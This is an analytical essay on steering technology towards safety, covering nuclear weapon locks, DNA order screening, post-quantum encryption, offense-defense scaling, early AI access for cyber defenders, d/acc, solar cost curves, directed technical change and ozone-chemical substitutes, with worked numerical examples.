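The probability *p* that an approved technology is protective depends on both the evaluator's accuracy and the share of proposals that are protective. Suppose an evaluator is right 80 percent of the time about both protective and harmful technologies, and the threshold for acting is a *p* of 75 percent. If half of all proposals are protective, *p* is 80 percent, so the funder should act. But if only 30 percent are protective, the evaluator approves 24 protective proposals and 14 harmful ones out of every 100, so *p* is about 63 percent, which is below the threshold.

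If a second evaluator of the same accuracy independently approves the proposal, the chance rises to 87 percent. It rises much less if both evaluators trained in the same field and tend to make the same mistakes, which supports Nielsen's advice to choose evaluators from different backgrounds.

The rule works less well when many funders apply it separately. Sandberg sees an advantage in having several funders, because only one has to recognise a protective technology's value for it to be funded. But a harmful technology that looks protective also needs only one funder to misjudge it. If ten funders each have an independent 20 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one funds the technology is 89 percent. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful action becomes likely because any one of many well-meaning actors can take it alone. Funders can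 reduce the danger by sharing their assessments before any of them commits money.

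## Safety and defensive technologies: how they lower risk and where they fail

A funder can choose the right protective technology and see it invented in time, but still get little protection because someone has to install it. This often means adding it to equipment designed without it, and the people who use that equipment may resist. Locks on American nuclear weapons, for example, took a long time to install even though a president had ordered them.

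### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It is a safety technology because it modifies the weapon itself. The weapon remains just as destructive, but a thief or a rebellious officer can't easily use it.

By around 1960, the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. American inspectors at one allied airfield found a plane loaded with working nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for permissive action links (PALs) were under way.

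In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out five possible programmes. The smallest covered mainly the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and some allied aircraft, and would take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which Wiesner expected to be complete by August 1964.

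The programme to install permissive action links (PALs) finished about twelve years late. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in Europe still had no PALs. Installing them took another two years.

The delay came mostly from the armed forces, which didn't want the lock. Wiesner reported that usable hardware already existed and would cost relatively little. A commander needs a weapon that always works when ordered and never works otherwise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both, and they put readiness first. The name was also a concession to them, because "permissive" sounded less restrictive than the original "prescribed action link".

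Wiesner tried to reassure the commanders by pointing out that officers at any level could hold the code. In an emergency, a headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore both readiness and control to their old levels. The protection therefore depended on who held the code as well as on the lock.

The delay in installing permissive action links (PALs) already mattered during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Some weapons had PALs by then, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

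Nobody can say how much permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, have reduced the risk of nuclear war. No one is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authorization, but that was also true before the locks existed.

### The story of the eight zeros

According to a popular story, which Sandberg mentions as a possibility, the US Air Force made its launch codes useless by setting them all to 00000000. The source is Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles, who wrote in 2004 that crews had used the eight zeros from 1962 to 1977. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon told Congress such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

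Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 revision required crews to keep the code switches at eight zeros under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. To unlock the missiles, a crew member only had to turn one more switch. The manual dated March 1978 was the first in the series to mention an unlock code. Blair also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. In 1977 the command decided to remove the code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with the order to fire.

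Blair seems to be right on the main point. Before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, so the code gave no protection against a crew that decided to launch. The Air Force might still be literally correct in its denial if it does not count a fixed switch setting as a code.

However, this evidence concerns missiles in the United States, whereas Kennedy's memorandum covered weapons in NATO commands. It doesn't show that anyone set trivial codes on the PALs in Europe.

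The 1977 change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one member of each pair sleep on duty. The main safeguard had been two people watching each other, and a real code could partly replace it. The armed forces had come round to PALs in Europe for a similarly practical reason. With locks fitted, commanders could spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without losing control of them. In both cases a safety technology became easier to adopt once it gave its users something else they wanted.

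### Why late additions protect less

The first PALs were added to existing weapon designs. Their makers soon realised that an intruder might get around such a lock, so they put later ones deep inside the weapon and made the weapon disable itself if anyone tampered with it. Wiesner had foreseen the problem. In his 1962 memo, he admitted that the available locks could not fully protect a weapon seized by an organised group, and recommended building better ones into the electronics of all future weapons.

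Some bombs could not easily take the electromechanical locks, so Wiesner's plan gave them mechanical combination locks as an interim measure. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

Sandberg cites a rule from security engineering that security should be "built in, not bolt-on". By the time a product is in use, its designers have settled how its parts fit together, and its users have settled how they store, train with and repair it. A safety device added later has to fit all of these, and each compromise can weaken it. Sandberg thinks this applies even more strongly to organisations, where security has to become part of how people work.

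Wiesner's advice also suggests a way to deal with the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before people understand its dangers. He wanted the lock in every future weapon so that "the option of a permissive link would always exist", even if nobody chose to use it. A safety feature is often cheap to include in the original design but may be impossible to add twenty years later.

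### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions or refuse the order. Screening is a safety technology because it changes the risky service itself.

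DNA screening was designed to catch sequences that resemble those already on a list. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA provider warns that this works less well now that AI can design sequences that look different but keep a dangerous function. Sandberg likewise argues that screeners need to go beyond lists of known pathogens.

According to Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, a US federal standard would require companies from 13 October 2026 to check DNA orders for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. As of 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than comparing it with a list of known dangerous sequences, so companies could reasonably disagree about which orders to refuse.

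The other weakness is that the federal rules apply only to science that the government funds, so privately funded customers can buy from suppliers that don't follow them. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that an executive order of May 2025 called for enforcement of the existing framework and a strategy for customers without federal money. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that only the enforcement is in place. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the system for federally funded science workable and wants Congress to extend it to everyone else.

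U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, providers would have to screen both orders and customers, and a federal standards agency would run a testbed for new screening tools. California has considered a similar bill, but customers could avoid one state's rules by ordering from another state.

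The same problem arises between countries. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty. If foreign companies have to screen in order to sell in the United States, many may find it simpler to screen everywhere. But the rules would give companies that do not sell there no reason to screen.

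DNA synthesis screening may not need to be universal. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the 2030 goals of their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio. It wants more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

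Suppose 80 percent of companies screen orders, and 90 percent of those would recognise a particular dangerous order. Someone who picked a company at random would then meet effective screening 72 percent of the time, but someone who knew which companies did not screen could avoid it entirely. Joshua and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which providers might let an order through. That uncertainty also makes it harder for honest customers and regulators to tell which companies are careless.

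### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Encryption that resists quantum computers is a defensive technology because it protects data without changing the quantum computer, whereas screening changes a risky service. It is unusual because the main threat was clear decades in advance.

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding which two large prime numbers multiply to give a known number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Post-quantum cryptography uses other problems, which researchers believe are hard for both ordinary and quantum computers, and it runs on ordinary equipment.

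The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals in 2016 and accepted 69 into the first round. Researchers around the world then tried to break them. One scheme, SIKE, reached the fourth round before two mathematicians broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If governments had rushed to adopt SIKE, their data would have been less secure than under the encryption it replaced, which might fail later.

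NIST published its first three standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024. One, called ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which relies on different mathematics, as a backup in case someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM.

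Governments have set deadlines for the change. Under its draft transition plan of November 2024, NIST would discourage the most common older methods after 2030 and forbid all the vulnerable ones after 2035. The British National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to find out what they need to change by 2028, and to finish the most urgent changes by 2031 and the rest by 2035. In its 2025 roadmap, the European Union tells member states to begin by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. The US National Security Agency wants most new equipment for national security systems to comply from January 2027.

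The speed of the move to post-quantum cryptography depends heavily on who has to act. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key agreement. A few companies make most browsers and can update them automatically, so most users didn't have to do anything. Replacing digital signatures is slower because the organisations that issue them, the software that checks them and the devices that store them all have to change. Some of those devices are satellites or industrial controllers that nobody expected to have to update.

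### Mosca's inequality

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and keep them until a quantum computer can read them. Protection can therefore come too late even if it arrives before the computer does. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years migration takes, and *z* the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. Protection is late if

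*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years after sending it, replacing its encryption will take 8 years, and a computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 12. The last record sent with the old encryption, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18 but can be read from year 12, so it is exposed for six years. Any record sent with the old encryption after year 2 is exposed for some time, because it must stay secret past year 12. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have to finish migrating within two years.

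Each year cut from the migration shortens the exposure by a year, and each year the hospital waits before starting adds one. Records that must stay secret for 30 years are exposed for 26 years. A password that will be changed within a year is safe, since 1 + 8 is less than 12. The hospital cannot protect messages after someone has recorded them, so it should start with the data that must stay secret longest, even if other systems are easier to change.

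Signatures are different because an attacker can't forge them with a quantum computer until one exists. For most signatures *x* is close to zero, so the hospital in this example would have four years to spare. The exception is a device that will trust the same signature key for decades.

The value of *z* is very uncertain. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a widely used form of encryption would take a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney cut this to less than a million, although the calculation would take days rather than hours. Both figures were far beyond any machine then in existence, but the reduction did not depend on better hardware.

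The time needed to replace a cryptographic method is easy to underestimate. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, was weaker than its designers had intended. NIST's deadline for abandoning it is the end of 2030, 25 years later.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Quantum computers threaten encryption that relies on particular kinds of mathematics, so encryption based on different mathematics can defend against them. In most conflicts, though, attackers and defenders both keep improving, and their added investments don't simply cancel out. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask who gains when both sides invest more.

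In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, greater investment by both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a ground invasion, for example, neither country can do much if each has only a few soldiers. With somewhat larger armies, the invader can concentrate its troops and pass through gaps in a long border. With very large armies, the defender can cover the whole border.

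A simplified version of the software case shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, and each side has the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker succeeds by finding at least one that the defender missed. If all the searches are independent, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰

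| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

When attackers and defenders both get better at searching software for flaws, attackers benefit at first, because they find more flaws and defenders still miss most of them. As searching improves further, defenders find nearly all the flaws. An AI system that helps both sides search could therefore make software either more or less secure, depending on how well they could already search.

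The last row also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds before anyone exploits it. If each side finds 99 percent of flaws, but users install only four fifths of the repairs in time, the attacker's chance of success rises from 9.5 percent to about 90 percent. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, so defenders may never find as large a share of flaws as the last row assumes.

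The pattern holds only when there is a limited number of openings that a defender can close, such as gaps in a border. Nobody knows whether the ways to engineer a dangerous virus are similarly limited, but the question matters less if a defence works regardless of the virus, as a good mask does.

### Early access for cyber defenders

In 2026 AI companies began giving defenders first access to their strongest models for security work, so that defenders could improve their search for flaws before attackers did. In the model above, if both sides find 10 percent of flaws, the attacker succeeds 61 percent of the time. If only the defenders improve to 50 percent, the attacker's success rate falls to 40 percent. Once attackers also reach 50 percent, it rises to 94 percent, unless the defenders have improved further by then.

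In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets people and companies that verify their identity use OpenAI's models for defensive work with fewer restrictions. Anthropic took a narrower approach in April with Project Glasswing. It gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not release it to the public.

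Anthropic set no fixed length for this head start. In practice, it lasts until a competitor releases a similar model or someone steals one, and defenders don't control either event.

The evidence that early access speeds up repairs is much weaker than the evidence that it helps find flaws. When Anthropic announced the project, it reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but that over 99 percent of those it had found were still unpatched. That figure comes from the start of the project, so it is little evidence of how quickly repairs followed. A better test would compare repair times for similar flaws with and without early access, counting a flaw as repaired only once users have installed the fix.

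Fixing flaws could easily become the bottleneck. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and if a model finds a hundred flaws in a week, they have a hundred reports to check. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credit for using its models, which helps maintainers who need a better tool but not those who need more time. It offered only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

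Selecting who gets access also leaves people out. A bank in the programme may be safer, while a small hospital with old software waits for its suppliers to act. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so the hospital may be in more danger for a while after others have applied the fix.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin set out d/acc, his defensive variant of the approach, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development. He wants to speed up technologies such as clean indoor air, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true online.

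Buterin's two main criteria are that a technology should shift the balance towards defence and that it should preferably do so without a central authority that decides who deserves protection. The second criterion reflects his worry that a government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could itself become one. An air filter does well on both because it protects everyone in the room and doesn't require its owner to obey an authority.

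DNA screening and PALs do badly on the second criterion, decentralisation. Screening works only if someone decides which orders to refuse, and PALs are designed to limit control to a few people. Early access to AI models has the same problem, since the company chooses which defenders get it. Yet if a company gave everyone a powerful tool for finding software flaws, attackers would have it too. The two criteria can therefore conflict for dangerous dual-use technologies, and a strict supporter of decentralisation would have to give up some useful protection.

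*Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, illustrates the best case for d/acc with an analogy to chess engines. It suggests that engines win more by avoiding mistakes than by brilliant attacks, and that a society that avoids disasters can likewise expect progress to happen on its own. But the post also gives the counterexample of the First World War, which was extremely long and bloody because trenches and machine guns strongly favoured defenders. Making attack harder prevents harm if it deters people from attacking, but it can prolong the fighting if they attack anyway.

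Another criticism is that defences may not be ready in time if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Buterin took this seriously in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), proposing to make people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that was not enough, to prepare a way to cut the world's AI computing power sharply for a year or two. This brings d/acc closer to the approach of Sandbrink and colleagues, which also includes slowing dangerous technologies.

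### From invention to protection everywhere

Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case of the disease was in 1977. For most of that time, only rich countries could control smallpox. In 1967, when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign, the disease was still killing about two million people a year.

The technical improvements that helped eradicate smallpox were modest. Freeze-dried vaccine could survive for weeks in hot climates, and a simple forked needle let people with little training give vaccinations using less vaccine. Health workers also learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, so they did not have to reach everyone. Funders might do more good by making an existing protective technology cheaper, sturdier or easier to use than by looking for a new one.

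Sandberg favours defences that are simple and spread easily, because they become cheaper and are more likely to be available where people need them. Uneven protection can also create new danger. *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of flood barriers, which can increase erosion on neighbouring land, and suggests that well-protected countries may take more risks because others would bear the consequences. It recommends raising the lowest level of protection before the highest.

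How much the remaining gaps in a defence matter depends on the threat. In the earlier example, a defence cuts the annual risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Suppose it covers only 80 percent of the places where the catastrophe could start. If the threat is an accident that is equally likely in any of them, the risk falls to 0.28 percent. If the threat is an attacker who can find the unprotected places, the risk may stay close to 1 percent until somebody protects those as well.

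## Replacing a risky technology and steering research towards safer ones

Safety and defensive technologies leave a danger in place, so they have to keep working for as long as the danger lasts. A substitute, which gives similar benefits with less risk, can lead people to give up the dangerous technology. But it has to do the same job well and cheaply enough, and somebody has to take the old product out of use. Solar power, for example, has become extremely cheap, yet the world still gets most of its energy from coal, oil and gas.

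### How solar power became cheap

Companies first used solar cells commercially in 1958. Since then, the cost of solar power has fallen to less than a thousandth of its original level, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022).

The fall in cost follows a learning curve, in which unit cost drops by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Sandberg puts the drop for solar modules at 20 percent per doubling, so after *n* doublings the cost is 0.8ⁿ times the initial cost.

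| Doublings | Cumulative production | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 51% |
| 5 | 32 | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11% |

The early doublings of total solar panel production cost little because so few panels had been made. Going from one megawatt to two takes one more megawatt of panels, but doubling a total of a thousand megawatts takes another thousand.

Governments paid for many of these early doublings. The United States bought solar cells for satellites and, after the oil crisis of 1973, for trials on the ground. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Chinese companies later built enormous factories to meet the growing demand. Sandberg thinks the original motive may have been fear that fossil fuels would run out, and that pollution and climate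 change became strong motives later.

A funder who wants to repeat this needs to know how fast the substitute's cost will fall. Suppose a substitute costs four times as much as the product it should replace. If its cost falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, cumulative production has to grow about 74-fold before the two cost the same. If the cost falls by only 10 percent per doubling, it has to grow about 9,000-fold. Many technologies never get cheaper. Way and colleagues report that carbon capture has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, and that nuclear power has become more expensive.

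It is also uncertain how much of the fall in price was caused by buying panels. Forecasters can assume either that cost depends on cumulative production or that it falls by a fixed percentage each year. Way and colleagues say that the two methods have been about equally accurate, because production of improving technologies usually grows exponentially, which makes the two patterns hard to tell apart. If cost depended only on time, the German subsidies would have bought many panels without making later ones any cheaper. That seems unlikely for solar power, since companies build huge automated factories only when they expect customers. Still, the learning curve alone doesn't show how much any one subsidy lowered the cost.

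### Forecasts of solar costs and the survival of fossil fuels

Most energy models badly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent, and none reached 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year, to about a fifth of its 2010 level, compared with about three quarters under the average projection. Many modellers had assumed a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums.

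Way and colleagues instead extrapolated from learning curves, using a method that researchers had tested on roughly 6,000 forecasts covering 50 technologies. They compared scenarios for the world's energy system and found that replacing fossil fuels by around 2050 had about an 80 percent chance of costing less than continuing to rely on them, even without counting damage from climate change. The expected saving was between $5 trillion and $15 trillion, depending largely on how much weight they gave to future costs. In 2050 the world would spend $140 billion more on electricity grids but about $400 billion less on the energy system as a whole.

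These forecasts estimate what clean energy will cost if people build it, but they don't predict whether people will. Their data end in 2020. The International Renewable Energy Agency reports that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of about 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, roughly 90 percent less than in 2010 but almost the same as in 2023. One year of nearly flat costs is weak evidence against the forecasts, which allow for temporary setbacks.

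Fossil fuels still supplied about four fifths of the world's energy in 2024, and carbon dioxide emissions from energy reached a record, partly because energy demand is growing. If the world uses 100 units this year and 102 next year, and clean sources supply the two extra units, fossil fuel use doesn't fall. Existing power stations are also replaced slowly. Way and colleagues put the lifetime of large energy projects at 25 to 50 years, so only about 2 to 4 percent of capacity needs replacing each year.

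Cheap substitutes can lower the price of the product they replace. If drivers switch to electric cars, demand for oil falls, and the lowest-cost producers can cut prices to keep their remaining customers. Way and colleagues therefore conclude that governments will still need policies that discourage fossil fuels, although most of the transition would save money.

### Why researchers follow existing markets

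A risky technology that dominates a market tends to attract the research that would improve it. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models this with an economy that uses "clean" inputs, such as solar power, and "dirty" ones, such as coal. Each researcher works on improving either clean or dirty machines, depending on which offers the higher expected profit.

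An inventor can sell more improved machines in a larger market and build on better existing machines in a more advanced sector. Both advantages favour the dirty sector if it is ahead. The clean sector's product is then scarcer and sells for a higher price, which encourages research there. But if the clean and dirty products are good substitutes, this price effect is too weak to offset the dirty sector's advantages, and researchers keep improving the dirty technology.

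Let *r* be the productivity of clean technology divided by that of dirty technology, and let ε (epsilon) be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. If researchers are equally likely to succeed in either sector, and their latest inventions have not yet changed *r* much, the expected profit from clean research is roughly

*r*^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

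times the profit from dirty research. Here α is the share of income spent on machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. If clean technology is half as productive and ε is 3, clean research pays only about 40 percent as much as dirty research. Without a subsidy, nobody chooses it and the gap widens.

A large enough subsidy makes clean research pay better than dirty research, and once clean technology has caught up, researchers keep working on it without the subsidy. In the model's calibration, whichever technology attracts all the researchers improves by 2 percent a year. Clean technology that starts half as productive as dirty technology would therefore take about 35 years to catch up. If the government waits ten years before acting, dirty technology improves in the meantime and catching up then takes 45 years, so clean technology catches up twenty years later than it would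 have without the delay.

A temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 in this calibration, and the environment is initially healthy enough. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still redirects research, but better clean technology makes the economy grow, and the larger economy uses more dirty inputs too, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, the economy needs both inputs together, and disaster is avoidable only if growth stops.

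How well one technology replaces another can change. Solar power is a poor replacement for coal at night unless people can store it, so cheaper batteries make it a better substitute. A funder might therefore do more to advance a substitute by working on whatever limits its use than by improving the substitute itself.

### Why a tax and a research subsidy work better together

The model includes two market failures. Polluters ignore the harm they do to others, and researchers ignore how much later inventors will gain from building on their work. A carbon tax corrects the first failure directly. It also pushes researchers towards clean technology, but a tax high enough to redirect research on its own makes energy needlessly expensive while most people still depend on fossil fuels.

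Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which a carbon tax without a research subsidy must start 40 times higher than a tax combined with one. Using the tax alone still usually does less harm than delay. In another example, waiting ten years to introduce the best policy does as much harm as permanently cutting consumption by 8.5 percent. Both figures depend on assumptions about how easily one input can replace another and how much future welfare counts, so they are more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

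The model's optimistic conclusion also depends on the environment deteriorating gradually and being able to recover, which allows the old technology to remain in use for a while. Even with an elasticity of 10, clean inputs take thirty years to reach 90 percent of production. If a single group could use the dirty technology to start a pandemic, thirty years of declining use could still be disastrous. The government would have to restrict the technology as well as subsidise its replacement.

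### Evidence from car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested these ideas on the car industry. They followed 3,412 companies and other patent holders from 1986 to 2005. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those the inventor had sought to patent in Europe, Japan and the United States.

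The researchers used fuel prices as a stand-in for a carbon tax. Because companies sell to different countries, a tax rise in Germany affects some more than others. To estimate each company's exposure, the researchers averaged fuel prices across countries, giving more weight to larger economies and to countries where the company had filed more patents between 1965 and 1985, before the study period began. They could then compare companies that faced different price changes in the same year.

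A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology they had patented before. A 10 percent larger stock of past dirty patents was associated with about 5.6 percent more new dirty patents, but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. A company's inventors also produced more clean patents in countries where other companies had already produced many.

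This supports the claim that prices can steer research, although the study wasn't a randomised experiment and measured patents, not cars on the road. Some patents classed as "dirty" make petrol engines more efficient, which reduces emissions per kilometre but may encourage people to drive more. When Aghion and colleagues examined these patents separately, the effect of fuel prices on them lay between the effects on clean and on purely dirty patents.

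The study gives no support to the other half of the recommended policy. Government spending on research into energy-efficient transport had no significant effect on clean patents, which surprised the researchers. The estimate is fairly precise. For a doubling of spending, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 percent fewer clean patents to 3 percent more. Governments may spend more where their companies are behind, which would hide a benefit, or public money may have replaced research that companies would have paid for anyway. In either case, funders should not assume that a grant labelled for clean research will change what companies invent.

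### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Sandberg also counts the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals as substitute technologies. After chemists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, the United States and a few other countries banned them in most spray cans, where other propellants worked well. Replacing them in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for alternatives by the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a different chemical.

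Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs, then tightened the limits until they became a phase-out. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Chemical companies now had a guaranteed market for replacements, so they sold hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none.

Many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, which replaced a CFC in car air conditioners and many refrigerators, warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced has several times that effect, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But the use of air conditioning was growing quickly, and HFC emissions would have grown with it. In 2016 governments therefore adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol,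 which commits most countries to cutting their use of HFCs by at least 80 percent over the following decades.

Some alternatives barely affect the ozone layer or the climate. One is isobutane, which German manufacturers began using in household refrigerators in 1993. It is flammable, though, and that matters more in a large air-conditioning system than in a kitchen refrigerator. Regulators who assess a substitute only for the risk it is meant to reduce may have to replace it twenty years later because of another risk.

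Some people kept using the old chemicals even after good replacements were available. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries should have ended production by 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could detect the rise only because a worldwide network of instruments was measuring the gas.

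### Delivering vaccines without a virus

Some vaccines use a modified virus to carry genetic instructions into the body's cells. Others, such as the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, use tiny droplets of fat instead. Avoiding viruses can be safer for society as well as for the patient, because research on making viruses better carriers may also produce knowledge that helps someone make a dangerous virus worse.

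Sandberg's example is wildlife vaccines that spread from animal to animal. Some scientists have proposed them as a way to eliminate a disease in wildlife before it reaches people. Releasing a virus designed to spread is risky, and Sandberg suggests that non-viral delivery could achieve the same goal more safely.

A vaccine that doesn't spread may not offer comparable benefits, however, because it has to reach each animal separately. That may be practical if the animals live in a small area and will eat bait, but not if millions of bats live in remote caves. In human vaccination, where a nurse can reach each person, non-viral delivery is a much closer substitute. Sandberg also suggests making a virus's modifications impossible to inherit, as a compromise for cases where people use a virus anyway.

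### Paying for protection that markets undersupply

Companies invest too little in many protective technologies because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. A pandemic vaccine earns nothing if the pandemic never comes, and if it does, governments will press the manufacturer to keep the price low. Sandbrink and colleagues see roles here for public research funding, regulation and philanthropy. These tools differ mainly in who loses money when a project fails and how much the funder has to know in advance.

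| Tool | Who pays if the project fails | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | Early research with no clear product | The funder has to pick good projects |
| Prize | The competitors | A goal that is easy to test | Competitors need money before they win |
| Purchase commitment | The producer | A product that people need but cannot afford | The funder has to specify the product early |
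| Standard | Producers and customers | A protection that already works | Rules may preserve an outdated method |
| Liability | Whoever develops the protection | Harm that a court can trace to someone | A company cannot pay for a global catastrophe |

Suppose a defence costs $100 million to develop and has a 20 percent chance of working. A funder can give a $100 million grant and accept the risk of failure. To persuade a company to take that risk, the funder would have to offer a prize of at least $500 million. Either the grant or a $500 million prize would cost the funder $100 million on average, but a small laboratory may be unable to raise the money to compete for the prize. A prize is more attractive when the funder doesn't know which of many possible teams is most likely to succeed.

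Funders have recently supported research on both AI and vaccines. In February 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of AI safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and its funding had reached £27 million by February 2026.

In May 2025 the US health department announced a $500 million programme to develop vaccines from chemically inactivated viruses that would protect against whole families of viruses. Three months later the department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost as much. Nobody knows which method will produce a broadly protective vaccine first, so backing one while dropping the other looks like a poor hedge. Winding down the mRNA projects also moved public money away from the best-tested form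 of non-viral delivery.

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA awarded a total of $8.5 million to the three best teams in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. A prize suited this task because the organisers could plant flaws in real programs and check whether each repair worked. They rewarded teams for repairing flaws as well as finding them.

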